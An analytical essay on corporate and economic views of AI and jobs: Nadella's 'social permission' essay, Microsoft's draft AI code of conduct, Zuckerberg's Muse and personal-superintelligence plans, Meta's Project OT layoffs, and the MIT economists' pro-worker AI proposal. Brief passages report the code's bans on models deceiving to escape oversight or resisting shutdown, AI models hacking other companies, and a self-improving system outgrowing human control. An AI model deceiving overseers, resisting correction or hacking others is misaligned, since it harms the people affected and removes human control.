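By June Microsoft's message had shifted, as OpenAI's did in the same months. "You can't say, hey, all white-collar jobs are gone," Nadella said, in remarks the Miami Herald took from Business Today. He added that the industry could not also describe AI as a possible weapon and then use all the electricity for its data centres. Suleyman had not said that all white-collar jobs were gone, but a reader of the February headlines might have thought so. Nadella qualified the company's message but gave no new forecast of how many tasks AI would take over, or when.

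He had made his main argument in a 14 June essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", which drew more than 28 million views on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. Nadella warned that companies in every industry could lose value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He wrote that there was "no societal permission" for AI that "hollows out entire industries" and that the political system would not tolerate it. In a Wall Street Journal interview that month, he said the industry had to "do the hard work in earning the social permission". Infinity Compliance's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella*, a repost of the interview, adds that he thought people needed to feel they had agency and economic opportunity. He said companies now had to "walk the walk", not just tell a better story.

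Nadella could mean two things by "permission". He may mean consent, in which case he is making a moral claim that companies should not remake people's working lives unless those people agree to it. His remarks about agency fit this reading. But his sentence about what the political system will tolerate fits better if he means the absence of a backlash. That would make his point business advice, which a company could follow by lobbying well or by moving slowly enough that nobody organises. In a country where workers had lost so much economic leverage that their objections no longer worried anyone, a company could avoid a backlash without getting their consent.

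His moral argument is also mainly about companies. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (climateerinvest, 2026) reproduces the opening of the essay, where Nadella says he has been thinking about "the future of the firm" and how organisations will keep learning and stay distinctive. He fears that a firm that sends all its know-how to an outside AI model will end up buying back the same skill as its competitors. He proposes that each firm own a system that learns from its staff and data, and use whichever models suit it.

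In the tax office, such a system might record how the best clerk settles disputes with the tax authority. Under Nadella's plan, this knowledge would stay with the office rather than leak to an AI company that also serves a competitor. That benefits the owner, but it is less clear that it benefits the clerk. The owner had to keep paying her for what she knew, and once the system has learned it, the office may be able to manage without her. Spreading AI's gains among many firms therefore doesn't ensure that the workers in those firms share them.

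Nadella has an answer to this in principle. He wrote that "human capital" and "token capital" must grow at similar rates, which would keep inequality from widening, according to Business Today (2026). Human capital is what a firm's people know and can do. Token capital is, roughly, the AI capability the firm has built up (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process). But this condition is very hard to meet. If a firm's AI improved by 30 per cent a year and its employees' skills by 3 per cent, after ten years the AI would be nearly fourteen times as capable and the employees about a third more skilled. To keep the growth rates similar, the firm would have to help people learn far faster than they ever have, or hold back its AI.

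### What Microsoft sells

The essay suits Microsoft's business well. In *Satya's Convenient Truth*, saanyaojha calls it a platform argument, since Microsoft already owns the software in which employees work, developers build and companies store their data. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's own models lag behind the competition and that it is trying to keep companies tied to its cloud service, Azure, and to bundles of AI and Office products. A company in that position would prefer that no single model matter very much. In March 2025 Nadella said that models were turning into interchangeable commodities, but in the 2026 essay he seems worried and no longer sure of this.

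Microsoft also has a more direct interest in other companies keeping their staff, because it sells much of its office software per worker. If the tax office pays $50 a month for each clerk's subscription, ten clerks bring in $6,000 a year. If the owner dismisses half of them, that falls to $3,000. This gives Microsoft a reason to prefer AI that helps employees over AI that replaces them. Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to do so, because they have no decades-old office subscription business to protect.

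The incentive is weak, though. If five clerks on $60,000 each leave, the owner saves $300,000 a year in wages. Microsoft would make up the lost subscriptions by charging just 1 per cent of that saving for the AI that does their work. It already rents out computing power by use through Azure, and it has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it stands to gain both from "a few models" and from everyone else's resistance to them.

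Nadella's argument may be sound even though it serves Microsoft's interests, and saanyaojha thinks he is probably right. But those interests help predict which parts of the argument Microsoft will pursue. The company has strong commercial reasons to help firms keep control of their data and much weaker ones to make sure that employees' skills keep pace with AI, because it also makes money from customers who buy AI to cut their payroll.

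### What the draft code puts first

Suleyman's principles became draft rules in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company opened to six weeks of public comment on 14 September 2026. Its starting point is that people matter more than AI and that AI must always be subordinate to them. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the code's red lines, which no customer can override. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people to escape oversight, or resist authorised people who try to correct them or shut them down. They must also stay within the goals they are given, and any other AI system they delegate work to must obey the same limits.

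When instructions conflict, Microsoft's AI code of conduct comes first, then the policies of "operators", then users' preferences. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that operators are the organisations and individuals that build products with Microsoft's models. A model should fail at a task rather than seriously break the code. When it works alone, it must have an agreed stopping point and needs new authorisation to continue past it.

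These rules would make a difference to safety if the models followed them. For now they are a statement of intent, since Microsoft said it was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. They also cover only the models that Microsoft AI makes itself, not other companies' models that run in Microsoft products.

Human control of this kind is different from workers' control over how their employer uses AI. Suppose the tax office builds its own assistant on one of Microsoft's models, so that the owner is the operator and the clerks are the users. The owner tells the assistant to send every simple return straight to the tax authority without showing it to a clerk. The clerks would like to see those returns, partly because checking them is their job, but the assistant should follow the owner. A human is still in control throughout, because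 the assistant can keep a full record of its actions and shut down as soon as the owner tells it to. Five clerks may still lose their jobs, and no red line on Gibson's list would prevent that.

Better control may even speed up the layoffs. An owner who worries that an AI system will invent deductions or ignore an order to stop has good reason to keep clerks. The owner has less reason to keep them if the model reliably stops when told, stays within bounds and shows its work.

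A code for models probably couldn't settle the matter anyway. Hennis points out that the code's ranking doesn't change laws or contracts, and workers would have to get their authority from those. If a union contract required the owner to negotiate before changing who checks the returns, the owner would have to do so no matter which instructions the assistant would follow. Microsoft's rule that models must not hide their actions from human auditors could then help the clerks, if the contract also let them see the records.

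### Microsoft's own staff

In May 2025 Microsoft cut about 6,000 of its own jobs, roughly 3 per cent of its workforce. Nadella told employees that the cuts were "painful but necessary" and linked them to the company's growing focus on AI. "This wasn’t about performance. It’s about priorities," he said, according to People Matters' *‘This was about priorities, not performance’*. *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the company cut about 9,000 more jobs in July, bringing the year's total to 15,000. Microsoft attributed the July cuts to "organizational changes" to help it succeed in a "dynamic marketplace" (Fortune, 2025). Three weeks later Nadella wrote to staff about the layoffs. *Satya Nadella on the ‘enigma of success’ in the age of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the combination of layoffs, record profits and heavy spending on AI as a paradox.

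There is little evidence that Microsoft's AI had taken over the work of 15,000 people. Nadella had said that spring that software wrote "maybe 20, 30%" of the code in some of the company's projects (Fortune, 2025). If writing code takes a third of an engineer's week and AI does a quarter of it, the saving is about 8 per cent of the week. That could justify some cuts among programmers, but it would not explain those in sales or in the Xbox video game business.

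The layoffs also cannot have paid for much of the AI. Microsoft was spending $80 billion that year on data centres and other infrastructure. Even if each of the 15,000 people laid off had cost it $200,000 a year, it would have saved only $3 billion, less than 4 per cent of that amount. The word "priorities" may be accurate, in that management wanted fewer people in some areas and more machines in others. Someone who loses a job that way has not, strictly speaking, lost it to a machine.

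The layoffs came before Suleyman promised to "grow human roles" and almost a year before Nadella's remarks on permission, so they don't show that either man broke his word. But Microsoft's employees could do little about such a decision. Nadella had told the people who left in May that their performance was not the reason, which suggests that better results would not have saved their jobs.

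## Meta: a personal superintelligence for everyone

Microsoft sells AI mostly to employers, while Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, deals mainly with individuals. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says this is why its AI will empower people rather than replace them. He argued this in a letter of about 600 words in July 2025 and an essay ten times as long in August 2026.

### "A dole of its output"

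Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* promises everyone a superintelligent assistant that knows its user well and helps with whatever they want to do, from creating things to being a better friend. Zuckerberg contrasts this with "others in the industry", who he says want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work" and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output".

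Zuckerberg named nobody, and no leading rival had publicly taken that whole position. In its charter, OpenAI referred to "most" valuable work rather than all of it, and promised not to concentrate power unduly. Altman's 2021 plan would have paid everyone a dividend, which Zuckerberg might call a dole, but Altman also expected people to find new jobs. Amodei thought a basic income would be only a small part of the answer. Mechanize's founders wanted machines to do all the work, but had no plan for anyone to direct the machines centrally. Musk's federal cheques came closest to a dole, but he recommended them nine months after Zuckerberg's letter.

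Zuckerberg's description of his rivals is a caricature, but it is partly right, because they had written in much more detail about what machines would do than about how people would live afterwards. His own letter has the same gap, because he didn't explain how someone with a personal superintelligence would earn a living.

### Empowerment, invention and balance of power

He tried to fill the gap on 10 August 2026 with Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which rests on three principles.

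Zuckerberg argues that individual empowerment is the source of prosperity. He says big advances often come from outsiders, such as the brothers in a bicycle shop who learned to fly and the bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity. Everyone would therefore get an agent that works around the clock, a tutor with "a PhD in every subject" and tools for starting a business with little money or staff. He adds that people disagree about what makes a good life, so neither experts nor an AI should decide it for them. The apprentice, Michael Faraday, is a weaker example than he seems. An AI tutor could have replaced the books he taught himself from, but not the salary and laboratory he had as an employee of the Royal Institution in London, where he made his discoveries.

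The second principle is "Invention, not automation". Zuckerberg writes that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but that there is no limit to the useful things superintelligence could invent for that person. But some inventions also automate work, such as the combine harvester and software that prepares tax returns without a clerk.

Zuckerberg bases his approach to safety on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same argument about hacking and business. Because people's interests conflict, he says, no single AI could be benevolent to everyone, so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence and let people check one another. PPC Land, which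 covers the advertising trade, points out that he leaves out the case where everyone has some AI and a few have far more.

### Where an hour of compute goes

Zuckerberg predicts "an abundance of jobs". His main argument is that compute, the processing power AI runs on, will always be limited, however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If people can use it to invent extremely valuable things, that will make more sense than using it to automate existing jobs. People's abilities could then grow faster than machines take over their work.

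This is comparative advantage again, with a guess about which work will be worth more of the machines' time.

Suppose an hour of compute earns $100 if a designer uses it to invent a product, and saves $40 in wages if the tax office uses it to do a clerk's work. The designer outbids the office, and the clerk keeps her job. But investors fund the best inventions first. Once the best remaining invention would earn only $30, the office outbids the designer and uses the hour to automate the clerk's work.

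The table extends the example to a case in which inventors could use 1,000 hours at $100 an hour, another 1,000 at $60 and another 1,000 at $30, while employers could use 2,000 hours to save $40 an hour in wages.

| Hours of compute available | Hours spent on invention | Hours spent on automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
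| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Compute is finite in every row, yet in the last two rows employers automate everything they can. For them to stop short of that, compute has to be scarce compared with the supply of inventions that earn more than $40 an hour. Zuckerberg's claim that there is no limit to what AI can invent does not guarantee this, because new inventions could keep coming but become less and less valuable.

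His conclusion therefore holds only if the supply of very profitable inventions grows at least as fast as compute. To increase its compute, Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and infrastructure in 2026, and Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wants Muse, its new AI agent, to use compute ten times as efficiently within a year. If efficiency rose tenfold for every task, 1,000 hours would do the work of 10,000, enough for every invention in the example and all the automation, with half the capacity left over. AI labour would also get cheaper, which would lower the ceiling that Amodei expects it to put on wages. Better AI should also increase the supply of inventions, but nobody knows whether that supply or compute will grow faster. Zuckerberg refers to "recent statistics" that favour his view, but as PPC Land notes, he doesn't cite any.

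The inventor must also be able to collect most of the value. A new treatment might be worth $100 to society for each hour of compute. If patients and rival manufacturers get $70 of that, the inventor will bid no more than $30, and the tax office will get the compute by bidding $40. Inventions also often fail, whereas an employer can be fairly sure how much a clerk's wages are.

Finally, the inventions have to create work for people. An inventor could design a machine that replaces workers, or a product that AI can make and sell without employees. Zuckerberg's examples of future jobs include one-person studios for custom toys or furniture, designers of games and stories, and "personal biologists" who work out individual treatments. He accepts that companies may shrink, but expects many more of them. If the average company went from ten people to two, there would have to be five times as many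 companies to keep employment the same, and all of them would need customers.

Zuckerberg does not seem to rely fully on the argument. He writes that workers will have a much harder time if labs focused on automating office work take the lead. If inventors could always outbid employers, it would matter much less which lab led, because Meta's rivals would also make more money by selling their compute to inventors.

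Meta's own Advantage+ system is an awkward case because it chooses the audience, placement and budget for advertising campaigns, which media buyers used to do. PPC Land reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the system was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year, more than Meta has disclosed for any of its other AI systems. This revenue doesn't measure wages saved, because many small advertisers never employed a media buyer and the system may simply place advertisements better. But Meta still earns a lot by using compute for work that people used to be paid to do.

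### A free agent and an auction

Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want more compute. He says the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to the uses people collectively find most valuable.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. It runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and can read a user's email, book travel and buy things. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. The free allowance is large, at up to 100 million tokens a week, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts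 in the first month and a half.

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that an auction measures what people are willing and able to pay, which is not the same as what society values most. In the example of the lawyers, suppose a clerk claims $5,000 in unpaid overtime from an employer that owes the same amount to 200 people. She would be foolish to spend more than $5,000 on extra compute, and may not have even that. The employer has $1 million at stake, so it could sensibly spend 200 times as much.

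Free access would still help her, since today she might have no lawyer at all. In a simple case, a free superintelligent lawyer might be so good that extra compute would make little difference. In a complicated case, where each side looks for arguments and evidence the other has missed, the employer's bigger budget could decide the outcome.

Even equal access would not give people equal power. Suppose the owner of the tax office and all ten clerks have the same agent and the same amount of compute. The owner can tell the agent to prepare every return. The clerks' agents could do that too, but the clerks don't own the business or decide who works there. Zuckerberg would encourage them to start their own businesses, but each customer's free agent could also do the work they would be selling.

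Meta's plan makes its AI very widely available but leaves Meta with most of the control over what the system does, what it costs, what it remembers and whether users can take their records elsewhere. Serious Insights wants people to have "the right to leave, not merely the right to log in". If Muse has three years of memory about how a self-employed bookkeeper works and what her customers want, she can't easily switch to a competitor unless she can take that memory with her.

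Meta's best answer to worries about dependence is its open models, because it can't take back or raise the price of a model that someone has already downloaded. On the day the essay came out, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that people can run on their own computers. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2.

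Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but argues that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems Meta designed (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). That goes too far, because users would presumably benefit too. Lane's point about competition is sound, though, and few people are likely to avoid relying on Meta by running a model at home. Zuckerberg told Sources that he doesn't expect billions of people to buy and configure a computer for this.

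### Who Muse works for

PPC Land found that Zuckerberg's essay never uses the words "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram". Advertising brought Meta $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In 2025 he said openly that the advertising and platform business "throws off a lot of capital", which let Meta pay for its superintelligence infrastructure out of its own cash flow, according to The Decoder.

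Advertising also gives Meta a reason to learn what people are about to buy. After the first letter, Dave Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, argued in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (2025) that Meta's advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic is its data on people's behaviour, and that Meta would gain if AI became more personal. An agent with access to someone's email and payment card could learn far more about them than Instagram can.

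Muse contains no advertising, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems. Meta can train its models on people's queries unless they opt out. It also planned to release a confidential version later in 2026, encrypted so that only the user holds the key. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that until Meta releases that version, the promise about advertising is a policy the company can revoke. Encryption would be a much firmer guarantee, because Meta could not use data it could not read.

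An agent that keeps a user's data private could still put Meta's interests ahead of the user's. Zuckerberg told Sources that Meta would eventually take "a very small cut" of transactions, possibly from the businesses that Muse's users buy from. Suppose a user asks Muse to find someone to prepare a tax return. One office charges $100 and pays Meta nothing. Another charges $120 and pays Meta 3 per cent. Choosing the second office would earn Meta $3.60 but cost the user an extra $20.

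This incentive is not evidence that Muse steers anyone. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping people achieve "their goals, not ours" and argues that nobody will adopt an agent that acts against them. The need to attract users should discourage obvious betrayals, but it would do less to prevent subtle ones, since a customer who never hears of the $100 office has no reason to complain.

The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that developers pay Meta $1.25 per million input tokens to use Muse Spark 1.3 privately, but only $0.10 if they let Meta train on their data. Users of the free Muse can opt out of training without paying extra. If Meta ever priced Muse the way it prices Muse Spark for developers, people with little money would have a good reason to give up their privacy.

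### The charge of "human replacement"

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who also criticised Mechanize's founders, told the Associated Press that Meta's path is "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He pointed to recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. He wants governments to help pause advanced AI development and to favour "controllable AI tools".

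Aguirre's charge is unfair as a description of what Zuckerberg wants. Zuckerberg writes that he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it, an objection that Amodei has to answer. But because Aguirre uses the word "ultimately", the charge is about where Meta's work will lead, whatever Zuckerberg intends.

Zuckerberg replies that billions of agents with different owners would keep one another in check. He also thinks that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will already have aligned them with people's interests. That doesn't follow, because billions of people use Meta's social networks and the company still had to reach a landmark settlement over the safety of young users.

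Zuckerberg says people must direct the "significant majority" of intelligence, but his own figures show how fragile that majority could be. He warns that an AI system able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from the same electricity. If such a system had 10 per cent of the world's compute and people's agents had the other 90 per cent, its share would count for 1,000 against the agents' 90, or about 92 per cent of the total intelligence. For people to keep even half, they would have to limit the system to less than 1 per cent of compute or get its improvements for their own agents as quickly as it made them. Zuckerberg gives no limit on compute for self-improving systems.

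Zuckerberg also says he should not be the only person who decides how Meta releases superintelligence, and he is giving the company's independent directors power to approve its safety criteria. But he controls the votes that elect those directors, which makes the board a rather weak check on him.

### Project OT

*Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that in June 2025, two months before the first letter appeared on Meta's website, the company was planning to have AI replace its own staff who review products for privacy and social risks.

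In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up a much bigger plan, Project OT (Organisation Transformation), at his compound in Hawaii. AI agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise the agents. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) found that executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 per cent, in two waves of layoffs.

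Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave of layoffs on the night of 19 May. The next day Meta carried out the first, laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. It moved another 7,000 into AI roles that week, The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026) reports. In June he admitted that Meta had "made mistakes" in the overhaul (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*). Meta confirmed the 60 per cent figure but said that it applied only to scenarios for certain teams, and that it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario.

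Meta's internal data suggest that the agents were nowhere near good enough for cuts on that scale. If a team of ten loses six people, each of the remaining four has to produce two and a half times as much to maintain output. Changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure code rose by 220 per cent in a year, but changes that reached users as new or better features rose by only 36 per cent. With a gain of that size, a team of ten could lose two or three people and keep up. Serious technical and security incidents also rose by 40 per cent, which created more work for staff.

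Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* suggests that disappointing results and staff anger may explain it. In July he told employees that agents had not improved as fast as he expected, though he still hoped for benefits within three to six months. If he cancelled because of the technology, he could revive the plan when it improves. He has promised only to make no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

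The layoffs also complicate his argument about finite compute. SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) reported in March that Meta was planning cuts partly to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure. Scarce compute is expensive, so a company that wants more of it has a reason to spend less on people, even if it uses the compute for invention. But even at a generous estimate of $400,000 each, cutting 8,000 employees would save only $3.2 billion a year, less than 3 per cent of what Meta planned to spend on AI.

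None of this disproves Zuckerberg's forecast for the whole economy, since he expects individual companies to shrink. Meta also trains electricians, carpenters and other tradespeople for free and guarantees them jobs where it builds data centres. This helps people who want such work, but probably not many of the software engineers it laid off.

Meta's employees had about as much access to AI agents as any workforce in the world, but little control over how the company used the agents. Meta required its American staff to have tracking software on their computers. The software recorded keystrokes and mouse clicks so that agents could learn to use a computer as a person does. Many employees believed they were training their replacements, and the share with a favourable view of the company fell from 74 to 55 per cent. Meta paused the tracking in June. When employees asked for time off because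 of the gains from AI, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told them to stop asking.

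## The economists' proposal for pro-worker AI

Zuckerberg's "abundance of jobs" depends on inventions that give people new work to do, and he expects the market to supply them. Three MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, think the market will supply too few. In February 2026 they published *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* through the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", and suggest nine ways for governments to encourage such AI.

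The definition is strict, so a tool that doubles a worker's speed or lets a beginner do an expert's job may not count as pro-worker.

### What makes expertise valuable

Expertise earns high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe air traffic controllers as crossing guards for the sky, yet American controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards around $40,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Controllers could therefore fill in for crossing guards, but not the reverse.

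A technology can therefore change pay by changing what the work requires or how many people can do it. The economists sort technologies into five types.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
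| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for others | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

The electric cable stripper can raise or lower an electrician's earnings, depending on how far the price of her work falls. Suppose she installs 100 metres of cable a day at $5 a metre and earns $500. With the electric tool she installs 200 metres. If competition cuts the price to $3 a metre, she earns $600, but at $2 she earns $400. A better version of the tool could also move her earnings in either direction.

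A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. Before it existed, one person had to draw blood, another had to analyse it and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. Now a medical technician can do the whole job. The device makes the technician more useful, but it also makes the skills of the people who used to do the job less scarce.

Computer networks created new work for electricians. Modern buildings needed far more cabling, and it was more complicated, so electricians had to learn to plan and maintain systems that had not existed before. No other workers lost these tasks, because nobody had been doing them. This is why the economists call new task creation the only "unambiguously" pro-worker type.

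The label is still a little too strong. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Warehouse picking was arguably a new occupation, but almost anyone could learn it, so it paid badly, and many of those jobs are now at risk of automation. Data science has been better for workers. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000. The economists say Amazon's jobs were closer to "more work" than to "new work". That is reasonable, but it means new tasks are sure to be good for workers partly because the economists don't count the ones that need little skill.

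### Sixty tasks out of a hundred

A simple model shows how new tasks affect the labour share. Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, each accounting for an equal share of income. People do 60 of them and machines do 40.

| | Tasks people do | All tasks | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Machines take over ten tasks | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Ten new human tasks are added | 60 | 110 | 55% |
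| 25 new human tasks are added instead | 75 | 125 | 60% |

In the third row, people do as many tasks as they did at the start, but their share of income has not fully recovered because there are now more tasks in total. After machines take ten tasks, it takes 25 new ones to restore that share. If the new tasks replaced tasks that machines did, instead of adding to the total, ten would be enough.

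Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls, if total income grows enough. Suppose the economy's income was $100 million at first and workers received $60 million. When their share falls to 50 per cent, income has to reach $120 million for them to still receive $60 million. After ten new tasks appear, $110 million is enough because workers' share has risen. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation can raise wages by increasing total income, and they do not want to stop automation.

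The model also leaves out who gets the new tasks. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work appeared across the range of American occupations, including skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, automation removed many factory and office jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. A clerk who loses one of the ten old tasks may not qualify for any of the new ones.

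### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Most have passed federal exams. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for its mechanics.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair. An airline might hire more people because repairs get cheaper, but it would stop paying a certified mechanic's wage. The AMT Assistant studies a mechanic's photographs and notes, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork, though the mechanic still has to know the job. It helps all mechanics tackle rarer faults, but it also lets junior mechanics compete for work that used to go to senior ones. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a job with rising demand and almost no competition.

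Only Liftoff is clearly pro-worker, and the economists admit that such tools may be rare. Even Liftoff would eventually harm some people, because an improved version would bring in competitors for the first generation of spacecraft mechanics. The economists say this worries them less, because most people dislike competition and AI cannot change that.

The economists' real examples are harder to classify. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has a tool that drafts maintenance reports, and its engineers reportedly finish them in half the time. But the form-filling tool in the tax office also halved the time per return, and it could have put five clerks out of work. The economists expect Schneider's tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages.

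The US Patent Office gave its examiners an AI search tool that finds earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. Almost 80 per cent of examiners had used one or more AI search features by June 2024. The economists "tentatively" call the tool pro-worker, if examiners use the time saved to make deeper comparisons. If examiners only do the same work faster, the tool may simply save labour.

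The best evidence comes from food delivery in China. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, so those with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot that turned their typed messages into speech and customers' speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers then did better than their hearing colleagues, probably because they had more experience. The chatbot helped them, but it seems closer to expertise-levelling than to a new task, since other couriers were already phoning customers.

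Two very similar tools show that whether AI is pro-worker depends heavily on the employer. Empowerment Companion, which a start-up developed with a social enterprise that employs disabled people, gives cleaners advice on each job and checks the result by camera. Amazon Flex is an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the tools are technically similar and differ in "intention rather than technology". They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. If the same software can be pro-worker in one company and not in another, a government that pays for the software does not thereby ensure that employers will use it in a pro-worker way.

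### The Turing trap and the new middle class

The proposal draws on two earlier arguments. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson blamed part of the enthusiasm for automation on Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks this test encouraged researchers to imitate people instead of building machines with abilities that people lack.

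Brynjolfsson uses Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, to illustrate the drawback of only automating existing work. Suppose Daedalus had built robots that did every job in ancient Greece, such as herding sheep, making clay pots and weaving tunics. The Greeks could have stopped working, but they would have had no vaccines, aeroplanes or telephones. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things nobody in ancient Greece was doing.

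This argument is a good one against building AI that only copies existing jobs, but it is weaker against AI that can also invent vaccines, as Amodei and Zuckerberg hope theirs will. Brynjolfsson's warning that replaceable workers lose bargaining power still applies to such an AI. He calls this a trap because the people who would most want to escape become less and less able to.

Autor took a more hopeful view in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class* (2024), suggesting that AI could help people with some training make decisions now left to a highly paid elite. Computers had instead taken over much of the routine work of clerks and factory workers, while making doctors, lawyers and managers more productive. Nurse practitioners in the United States already diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, and with good AI support they might do more of a doctor's work. Similar changes could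 create well-paid jobs in law, education and software, and patients and clients would pay lower prices.

Autor presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. He expected AI to help people who already had the basics of a job, not to replace training. But two years later, under the classification he helped write, a tool that moves work from doctors to nurses is expertise-levelling and so only ambiguously pro-worker. Most of the tools that might rebuild the middle class do not meet the economists' strictest test.

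### When novices catch up

The best-known evidence that AI helps beginners most comes from a software company's customer-support staff. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used data on 5,179 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered customers' questions by text chat. The company gave agents an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the tool gradually, the economists could compare agents who already had it with those who did not.

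Agents with the tool resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled resolved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The version published in 2025 reports an average gain of 15 per cent and a small drop in quality among the best agents.

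The tool had learned from past conversations, including what the best agents did differently, and passed some of that on to other agents. The best agents therefore supplied the most useful knowledge and gained the least from it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay workers for this data. They measured performance at one company over a short period, so their results do not show what happened to wages or to the number of support jobs in general.

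A tool that helps beginners most can raise or lower pay. Suppose ten experts each earn $40 an hour and ten beginners each earn $20, for a total of $600 an hour. A new tool then makes the beginners as good as the experts, and all 20 earn the same wage.

| New wage for everyone | Change for each beginner | Change for each expert | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | +$15 | −$5 | $700 |
| $30 | +$10 | −$10 | $600 |
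| $25 | +$5 | −$15 | $500 |
| $18 | −$2 | −$22 | $360 |

The result depends on how much more of the service customers buy and how many newcomers the tool brings in. Medical care could end up near the top of the table, because many people would see a nurse practitioner more often if it cost less. Customer support is less promising, since cheaper help would not cause people to have more software problems. In the bottom row, the tool is so good that the job needs no training, and even beginners are worse off.

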